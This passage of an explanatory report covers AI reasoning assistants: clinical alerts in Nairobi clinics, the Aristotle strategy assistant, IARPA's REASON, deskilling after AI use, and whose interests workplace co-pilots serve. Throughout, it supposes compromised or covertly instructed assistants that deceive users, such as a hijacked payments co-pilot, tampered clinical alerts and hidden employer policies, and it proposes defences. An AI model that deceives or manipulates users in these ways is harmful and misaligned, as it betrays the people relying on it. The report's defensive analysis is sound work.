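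A compromised co-pilot that controls the friction can also use it to deceive the clerk. It can ask about the invoice number but never about the phone call, or leave the deadline out of its list of evidence. Thinking first looks the most robust of these designs, because the clerk forms a view before the co-pilot has any influence. But the fraudster's email can still mislead the clerk directly, and the co-pilot can still change the clerk's mind afterwards.

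It would be safer to build the step into the payment software, which the co-pilot cannot edit. The software could have the clerk record a first opinion before opening the summary of a request to change an account. Before releasing the money, it could have the clerk enter who they spoke to at the supplier and on which number. A fraudster who had taken over the co-pilot could still argue that the call was unnecessary, but the payment would not go out with those fields empty.

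## How have assistants built to support reasoning performed in medicine, intelligence analysis and business?

Most experiments on assistants that ask, object or wait used laboratory tasks, but some developers have built reasoning assistants for a single profession. AI Consult, which checks the work of clinicians in Kenya, has the best evidence. It reduced errors in patients' records, but nobody has shown that it made patients healthier. Aristotle, an assistant for business strategy, made managers more confident without improving their plans on average. REASON, a US programme for intelligence analysts, has published its plans but apparently no results. No published study has tested any of them against someone trying to mislead the user.

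### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, and who often has no senior colleague to ask. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping to catch a possible heart defect that "I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

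*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The clinician fills in the patient's electronic record as usual. When they move on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of mild and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

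| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The team then considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A payments clerk would have the same difficulty if a co-pilot flagged a possible problem after the clerk had promised the supplier a payment. Early red alerts about incomplete patient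 histories were so frequent that the team relaxed the threshold. The design includes a green tick because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

### Fewer errors, once clinicians acted on the alerts

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

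| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. In the later period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. Errors still remained very common. Together, the published figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it.

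The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first month could easily have been due to chance. During that month, Penda noticed that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool and logged the alerts they would have seen, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert.

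Penda responded with what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers tracked how often each clinician left alerts unresolved and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the coaching. In the first month Penda also sped up the software, which had been too slow for many clinicians. The red alerts had not been reliably visible early on, and clinicians had more practice by the second period. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in test-related errors was slightly smaller after the coaching began. Still, the large fall in unresolved alerts suggests that a good assistant can achieve little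 if its users don't act on what it shows them.

The doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final colour for treatment was red, compared with 34% where it was green. A clinician who relied on green could therefore still miss errors, much as mistaken "harmless" verdicts misled analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial. The exact rates are uncertain because pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

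The share of visits in which a first check produced a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% for clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning medicine from the alerts. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that avoided red alerts.

OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

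### Better records, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days after the visit, with 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult saying they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.234). Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' later behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

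A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

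Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a margin of error from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of those in the control group. Neither result is strong enough to show a benefit or a harm.

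The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was an optimistic target given that about 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult before, since the trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

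Doctors who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits gave clinicians with AI Consult better ratings for their diagnoses, treatment plans and notes. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater in each category (odds ratios of about 1.7). This suggests better reasoning but doesn't prove it, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the records may have improved more than the thinking behind them. Antibiotic spending also fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

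The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the model's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28.4% of cases.

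So these clinicians erred mainly by relying on the AI too little, whereas physicians in other trials accepted wrong diagnoses from AI. Part of the reason may be that this trial, unlike the 2025 roll-out, added no incentives to follow the alerts. Some of the advice may also have been impractical. In the 2025 survey, clinicians had asked for recommendations that took account of which drugs were available locally.

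### Aristotle makes managers state a theory

A doctor can eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. *Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper in the journal Strategy Science, describes Aristotle, an assistant meant to improve the reasoning behind such plans. Aristotle is built around a "theory of value", an explanation of what would cause a venture to succeed. For example, one theory might be that software that predicts demand would stop restaurants from ordering too much food, which would reduce waste and raise profits. A manager can question or test each claim in this chain.

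The full system has ten specialised AI assistants, which help managers define the problem, develop and check a theory, assign probabilities, test assumptions and compare rival theories. The researchers trialled a reduced version with three: a brainstormer that proposed theories, a coach that explained and guided, and an assistant that passed each request to one of the other two. This version lacked the assistants that check a theory's logic and test its assumptions, which are the ones most likely to tell managers they are wrong.

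The trial took place in December 2024. The researchers recruited managers online in the US and the UK, and analysed results from 976 of an initial 1,349 after removing people who failed checks on attention and consistency. The trial had two stages:

1. Everyone watched a three-minute video about theories of value, then wrote at least 250 words on how a profitable start-up could halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in the theory from 1 to 7.
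2. Everyone revised their theory and updated both ratings. One group did so alone, another could consult ordinary GPT-4o, and a third could consult the reduced version of Aristotle, which ran on the same model. Both chat windows had the name "Aristotle", so expectations about the product could not explain any difference.

Two experts rated every theory before and after revision without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI than without it.

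| Measure | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence in the theory (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Quality, as rated by experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

The extra optimism of managers who used GPT-4o was reasonable, since the experts also thought their plans had become more likely to succeed. Managers who used Aristotle also grew more optimistic, but the experts saw no significant change in their plans' chances. Even people who revised alone raised their estimate of success by about 5 points, so working on a plan seems to make it look better to its author, and Aristotle added to that effect.

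*Beyond Black Boxes* puts more weight on the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience. With Aristotle, the quality of their plans rose by 0.42 points more than without AI (p = 0.046). The paper describes this as improvement "without confidence inflation", but it also reports that their confidence rose by 0.39 points more than without AI, a larger effect than in the whole sample. Perhaps their better plans justified the added confidence. The result for plan quality is fragile because it only just reaches the conventional threshold for significance and is one of many comparisons across subgroups and measures.

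The 113 participants with PhDs responded differently. Those who used Aristotle raised their estimate of success by 8.4 points more than PhDs without AI, with no significant gain in quality. Sixty-four percent of them sent only one message, compared with 34% of PhDs who used GPT-4o, and they more often asked the assistant to do the whole task. The researchers suggest that familiar-sounding causal language may have made Aristotle's answers seem more convincing.

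The trial shows that a structured assistant can do worse than an ordinary chatbot built on the same model, and that users' confidence is a poor measure of which one helped them. It doesn't show that the full system fails, because the researchers deliberately made it hard for Aristotle to show a benefit. They chose a fairly simple problem, recruited online participants and removed seven of the ten assistants. Managers who used AI also sent only 2.1 messages on average.

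### A grammar checker for intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts also reason about questions that may have no clear answer for years, and some of their sources lie. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for US intelligence agencies. Its *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) opens with a commission's finding that nearly all US intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence that Curveball was a fabricator.

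With REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), an analyst would write a draft report and the software would comment on it, pointing out evidence the analyst had not considered, strengths and weaknesses in the argument, and which explanation had the most support. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to an automated grammar checker and says it would not write the report. The call for proposals, which HSToday reproduces, defines evidence as information that supports or opposes a judgement, and reasoning as the stated justification for the judgement. Reasoning is weak if it contains logical flaws or fails to support its conclusion.

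*Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) describes Cogent, an earlier assistant that leaves the analyst to think of possible answers, then helps draw a diagram connecting each conclusion to its evidence and assumptions. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes a related system that, because "people lie," takes account of how credible sources are.

A calculation shows why credibility matters so much. Suppose an honest source would report mobile weapons facilities with probability 0.9 if they existed and 0.1 if they did not. The report would then multiply the odds that they exist by 9. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the source is a fabricator who would report them either way:

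P(report | facilities) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93

P(report | no facilities) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

The report now multiplies the odds by only about 2.5. An analyst who began with even odds should end up about 72% sure instead of 90%. More reports from the same source would not reduce the chance that the source is a fabricator.

IARPA planned to run REASON for nearly four years and have an independent team test whether it helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. According to GovConWire's *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (2023), each round of testing would use about 20 problems, each with a draft report and the question it was meant to answer. IARPA's page lists dozens of organisations that presented their skills to potential partners, but doesn't name the teams IARPA chose or give any results.

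IARPA does not appear to have published test results elsewhere either, but that is not evidence of failure. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the nearly four-year programme could run into 2027, and an intelligence agency may choose not to publish everything it learns. IARPA said in 2023 that there was "no guarantee of success", and for now REASON shows only what its designers want from such an assistant.

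In the Curveball case, analysts had some of the contrary evidence but discounted it. Software that displays such evidence more prominently helps only if analysts act on it. Similarly, Penda's clinicians initially left many good alerts unresolved.

### How the designs compare

| | AI Consult | Aristotle, as tested | REASON, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reasons first | The clinician, one part of the record at a time | The manager, who writes a complete theory | The analyst, who writes a draft |
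| When the assistant comments | Automatically, but it interrupts only for red alerts | When the manager sends a message | Automatically and on request, while the analyst writes |
| What it shows | A colour, a reason and a suggested action | New theories, explanations and guidance | Missing evidence, strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, and the best-supported explanation |
| Who can override it | The clinician, after acknowledging a red alert | The manager | The analyst |
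| Published evidence | Two studies with real patients | One trial with an imaginary start-up | None found in IARPA's published material |

In all three designs the person reasons first, an order supported by the laboratory experiments on forcing people to think. The trials don't show whether that order helped, because clinicians wrote their own diagnoses with or without AI Consult, and all the managers wrote a theory before anyone received help. To measure its effect, researchers would need another group in which the assistant went first.

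An assistant that waits for questions will miss some of the cases where it could help most, because people who are unaware of a mistake have no reason to ask about it. When Penda's clinicians had to ask for the assistant's help, they skipped it in about 40% of visits, and many of Aristotle's users sent a single message and stopped. Automatic alerts work only if they are usually right, and Penda devoted much of its development time to making them accurate.

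The content of the comments may matter too. AI Consult responds to a decision the clinician has already made, so the clinician can compare the response with that decision. Aristotle's brainstormer could supply a new theory, which made it easy for a manager to hand over the task. This might help explain why Aristotle raised confidence more reliably than quality, although GPT-4o could also write a complete plan and its users did better.

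Every user had the final say, but the right to override an assistant protects workers only if they can tell when to use it. The Kenyan clinicians used it often but not very selectively. They departed at least partly from the model's advice in 805 of the 1,000 red-alert cases, and in at least 723 of those the reviewers considered the advice appropriate.

### What the results can show about manipulation

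Neither the AI Consult studies nor the Aristotle trial included anyone trying to mislead the user, and IARPA has published no such test of REASON. Before launch, Penda's staff tried to make AI Consult fail so that they could improve its safety and usability, but Korom and colleagues describe no test of deliberate deception. The results therefore show how professionals respond to help that is honest and, in AI Consult's case, usually good, but not whether they would notice if the help were meant to mislead them.

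AI Consult's design gives little protection against a patient who lies. If a patient invents severe pain to get a strong painkiller, the clinician records the pain and AI Consult checks the prescription against that record. A green tick would rest on the patient's false statement, even though it would look like a second opinion. REASON is more promising here because it would search for evidence beyond the analyst's draft, though a careful adversary might plant some of that evidence.

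The methods that made AI Consult effective could make it dangerous if someone manipulated it. Suppose an attacker changed its instructions so that it raised a red alert whenever a clinician did not prescribe a particular company's drug. Clinicians would have learned from months of good alerts that red usually means a real problem. If the clinic still ranked them on unresolved alerts, each refusal would also make them look worse to their managers. Penda's ranking measures whether clinicians resolved the model's alerts, so it treats a clinician who ignores good advice the same as one who has noticed that the advice is bad.

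The low adherence in the later trial might limit the harm from such an attack, but ignoring a bad alert doesn't show discernment if clinicians often ignore good ones too. A better ranking would credit clinicians both for following sound advice and for rejecting unsound advice, based on doctors' review of a sample of alerts. A test with actors as patients could go further by mixing honest alerts with ones researchers had altered to serve a hidden aim.

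Penda's silent mode, in which the software checks a record without showing the clinician the result, also suggests a defence. A clinic could run a second copy in this mode, let only its quality team edit that copy's instructions, and have a supervisor review cases where the two copies gave different colours. This would expose an attacker who had changed one copy's instructions, but not the patient with the invented pain, because both copies would read the same record.

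## Do workers keep their judgement when the assistant is taken away?

A clinic that discovers someone has tampered with its assistant will probably switch it off, and its clinicians will then have to work without it. How well they do depends partly on how months of using it have affected their skills. Two studies found that people did worse without help after a period of using AI, but neither can show that the AI was the cause. Two other studies, both of doctors, found no such loss.

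Workers need to be able to spot manipulation without the assistant because it may be no help when an attack comes. It may be offline when a clerk receives a fraudulent email, it may misjudge the email, or the fraudster may control it. The clerk's own judgement may then be the only check left. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), computer scientist Catherine Menon warns that hospital staff who are used to AI may do worse than they did before it was introduced if a cyber-attack suddenly removes it.

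### Help, learning and deskilling

Suppose a clerk can spot 6 of 10 fraudulent emails alone and 9 of 10 with a co-pilot. The extra 3 come from the co-pilot's help and may disappear without it. To find out whether the clerk has learned anything, the firm has to test the clerk alone again some months later. A score of 8 would suggest lasting learning, and 5 would suggest deskilling.

The firm also needs to test clerks who never had a co-pilot. If their scores rose from 6 to 7 over the same months through ordinary practice, a clerk who used the co-pilot and fell to 5 is 2 points below where they would otherwise have been. If the emails in the second test were harder and both groups fell to 5, the co-pilot did no harm. Most studies of deskilling lack this comparison group.

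### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people in the US and the UK for four weeks. They had recruited 105, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The participants judged news items, each a headline with a picture, some real and some AI-generated. They attended sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each session had three parts:

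1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each, then judged them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer.
3. They judged new items alone.

The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. They were right to do so, because the researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged. The study therefore doesn't test whether people would resist a chatbot that is wrong.

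The unaided results depend on which part of the session one looks at.

| Unaided judgements | Change in accuracy, week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Before that day's chatbot conversations | −6.8 points (p = 0.127) |
| Right after that day's chatbot conversations | −15.3 points (p < 0.001) |

In MIT's article about the study, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons describes the 15-point fall as a change from before the study started. But participants had already used the chatbot once before the week-0 test in that comparison. The judgements they made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. Those fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance, and showed no sign of learning. The safest reading is that a month of good advice left people no better at judging news alone, and noticeably worse in the minutes after using the chatbot.

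Almost all of the larger decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. If participants had simply become more trusting, they should have accepted more real items too. They seem instead to have become worse at telling fake items from real ones, which is more worrying for anyone facing an attack.

Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot be sure of the cause. Participants may have been tired by the end of a 40-minute session, or less willing to make an effort by their third session. Each person also judged only four new items, drawn from a pool of 49, after each day's conversations.

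Participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether they had improved. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical but later feeling that the chatbot was teaching them, although the group as a whole had not improved. They classed another 14 as gradually becoming dependent on it. These categories are loose, since the paper quotes the same participant to illustrate both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

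### Did the style of the conversation matter?

Rani and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation, then checked which tactics correlated with better detection of fake items. Guiding people with questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18, which could be chance) and higher accuracy when people later worked alone (0.29, p = 0.047). Danry told MIT that an AI that tells people the answer is more likely to foster reliance, while one that asks questions is better at getting them to learn but takes more time and effort.

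This fits Danry's earlier work on assistants that ask questions, but it is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy, and with 21 tactics tested, some may pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The study also did not assign the tactics at random. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with the accuracy of judgements people made before that day's conversation. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

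Some ways of challenging the user were associated with worse results. People did worse alone afterwards when the chatbot had asked about their confidence (−0.42). Accuracy during the conversation was much lower when the chatbot played devil's advocate (−0.56), though it did this in only six of the cases analysed. If these patterns are real, an assistant that makes people doubt themselves may not teach them how to check.

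### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence from real work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had practised for an average of almost 28 years. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days but not others.

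In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0089), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found less even if they had never used AI. Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habits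 is more likely.

After the AI tool arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before its arrival. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates in the later period, both with and without AI. So could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues favour the loss of skill as the explanation, and point out that it would make AI look better than it is in randomised trials, because doctors in the comparison groups might have lost some skill too.

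Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for the software to mark something instead of searching the whole image. Such a habit could plausibly carry over to days without AI, but it could also disappear quickly.

### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma).

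Among less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed, and the improvement over the first phase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors stayed at 27% to 28% throughout. The AI therefore helped less experienced doctors while they used it, but they learned little from it, and neither group became detectably worse. The study could have missed small effects, since some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

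Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Over three years, one centre had AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving in those rooms. Weaker doctors showed no significant change.

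| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After the AI had been removed | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | In some rooms, while AI was in use in others | No decline; stronger doctors improved |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline lasted only while the doctors were still using AI on other days. In the news study, the drop was likewise clearest right after people had used the chatbot. If this explanation is right, workers are most exposed when an assistant they use every day suddenly fails, and an attacker who can disable it can choose when that happens. But the explanation doesn't fit Okumura and colleagues' results, because AI was in use throughout their study too. Three years of ordinary practice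 may have hidden a loss there.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the evidence of lost skill as a signal that needs further testing. That seems fair, perhaps even generous, since the Polish study is the only one of the nine appraised in detail that covers lost skill.

### What office workers report

For office work, the evidence is mostly workers' own reports. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. They said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own. They also reported that thinking critically generally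 took less effort with AI.

The survey cannot show that anyone's ability declined, because it questioned workers only once, and people who accept an answer without thinking may not notice doing so. Work can also take less effort because the tool is better. The survey does show what workers think of as checking. In their written answers, 125 of the 319 described judging the output against objective criteria, such as whether it met the client's requirements. Another 114 described comparing it with outside sources, and 23 described looking up the sources the AI had cited. A false summary from a compromised co-pilot could easily meet the client's requirements, so only the comparison with outside sources is likely to expose it.

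*Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning* (Elena Hayoung Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way people use AI changes how they feel about their work. In the experiment, 269 professionals did a writing task typical of their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some used it to work on their own ideas, and some were told to copy and paste its answer. Everyone then did a second task alone.

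Tkacik (2026), writing for Penn State, where Yin works, reports the results in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Compared with people who wrote without AI, those who copied from the AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. People who had worked on their own ideas with the AI scored about the same as those who had written alone.

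Copying at first raised enjoyment and satisfaction by up to 29%. But when the copiers had to write the second text themselves, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written both texts alone. They also still had less confidence in themselves and found the work less meaningful.

The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it could only show effects lasting a few minutes, and it measured feelings instead of skill. Being told to copy and paste may also feel more pointless than choosing to. The loss of confidence could still matter. In the survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, people with less confidence in themselves reported less critical thinking. A clerk who has spent months pasting in the co-pilot's answers might therefore lose confidence and be slower to challenge one, though nobody has tested that whole sequence.

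### What might make the benefit last

Only Okumura and colleagues' study comes close to showing a lasting gain in skill, and only among doctors who were already good. There are other hints of a gain from the guiding questions in the news study and from Su and colleagues' essay experiment. In that experiment, writers who had to develop an argument before the chatbot would draft text later judged passages faster on their own. In these cases people kept making their own judgements and had something to compare them with. When a doctor overlooks a growth, for example, the AI marks it while the camera is still pointing at it, so the doctor can learn what such growths look like.

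These conditions can't be enough on their own, because the Polish doctors had all of them too. Their AI also marked growths on the screen, and they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. The two studies' results also differ on who is at risk. Detection fell most at the Polish centres that had started with the highest rates, whereas in Okumura and colleagues' study the stronger doctors improved. Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of the fall at the best centres may have been a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

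### Is it acceptable to lose the skill?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to other things, such as making sure they have inspected the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

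The argument is strong when failures are accidental. Suppose a clerk and a working co-pilot together catch 95% of frauds. The clerk alone used to catch 80% but, after a year of relying on the co-pilot, would catch 60%. If p is the share of frauds that arrive while the co-pilot is working properly, and u is the share the clerk catches alone, then:

share of frauds caught = p × 95% + (1 − p) × u

| Frauds that meet a working co-pilot | Caught if the clerk's skill is intact | Caught if it has faded |
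|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 63.5% |

If the co-pilot fails at random 1% of the time, the firm misses one extra fraud in every 500 because of the lost skill. Regular training to prevent that would probably be a waste of money.

But p is a share of frauds, not of working hours, and a fraudster can change it. A fraudster who finds an email that the co-pilot misjudges can send it to every clerk in the firm, and one who can take the co-pilot offline can ask for the payment while it is down. The co-pilot may still work 99% of the time while most frauds arrive in the other 1%. In this example, once p falls below about 57%, a firm whose clerks have lost their skill catches fewer frauds than it did before it bought the co-pilot. A compromised co-pilot would do more damage than the formula suggests, because it would also reassure the clerk.

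Nobody gains by choosing which sums a calculator gets wrong. The same is true of much of what a co-pilot does, such as formatting letters or converting currencies, so a firm can let those skills go. Workers still need the skills for tasks in which an opponent profits from their mistakes. Bulk fraud is somewhere in between, because a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of firms can't time it to suit one firm's co-pilot outage.

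Unaided judgement is also a limited defence. Most people were never very good at spotting fraud, and phishing training improves them only slightly. Where a simple rule will do, such as phoning the supplier before every change of bank details, the firm depends less on the clerk's skill, so losing some of it does less harm. The loss matters more for an intelligence analyst, who has no such rule for deciding whether a source is lying.

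### Practising without the assistant

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. In another letter in the same exchange, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest similar sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Measuring unaided performance seems clearly worthwhile, because a firm that looks only at results with the co-pilot on would never see a decline.

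It is less clear that switching the assistant off preserves skill. The Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, and their detection rate on those days fell. If the fall reflects lost skill, practice alone did not prevent it. A payments office could add feedback by giving clerks a batch of old requests, most genuine and some fraudulent, and telling them afterwards which were fraudulent. A few frauds would be too few to judge one clerk, but the whole office's combined scores over a year could show whether clerks were getting worse at telling fraudulent requests from genuine ones.

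Some of these exercises should leave the co-pilot on and have it give a wrong answer. A clerk who recognises a forged request when working alone may still approve one when the co-pilot's summary wrongly shows everything as matching.

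## Whose interests does a workplace assistant serve, and what rules bind it?

A firm that tests its clerks with and without a co-pilot finds out whose skills are fading, and can use the results to plan training or to decide whom to dismiss. Many protections against manipulation carry the same risk, because they need data about how workers think, and the employer or the vendor usually controls that data. European law bans some of the most harmful uses, but its main rules for AI at work start only in December 2027, and most will not cover an ordinary co-pilot.

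### Worker, employer and vendor

The clerk uses the co-pilot, the firm writes its standing instructions and may read its logs, and a vendor builds and profits from it. None of them wants money to go to a fraudster, but their interests overlap less on other questions. A firm that is short of cash might instruct the co-pilot to favour holding invoices until the next payment run. This is an ordinary business decision if the manager announces it, but if the manager hides it, the clerk carries out the policy while believing each delay was the clerk's own choice. The vendor gains when the clerk consults the co-pilot about everything, including questions the clerk would learn more from working out alone.

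Hidden instructions matter even more in professions whose members owe duties to people outside the firm. An auditor's signature should show that a professional has judged the accounts independently. Suppose an audit firm wants to keep a client happy and tells its assistant to favour counting doubtful sales as income wherever the accounting standards allow either treatment. Each piece of advice could be honest and defensible, and the accounts would still come out the way the client wanted. In the Greenfields trial, an honest agent with an assigned preference determined most of the analysts' choices, so the firm would probably not need to pressure anyone.

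### The assistant's file on the worker

An assistant that protects the clerk by modelling what the clerk believes will gradually build a record of the clerk's weaknesses. Earlier objections to such models concerned outsiders stealing them, but the employer and the vendor may already have access.

| What the assistant has learned | A use that protects the clerk | A use against the clerk |
|---|---|---|
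| The clerk thinks a familiar thread proves who sent an email | Explain the mistake before the payment goes out | Cite it in a performance review |
| The clerk checks less carefully on Friday afternoons | Repeat the warning at that time | Send a less favourable contract to sign at that time |
| The clerk gives way when the co-pilot repeats its advice | Ask for the clerk's view first | Repeat whatever suits the firm or the vendor |

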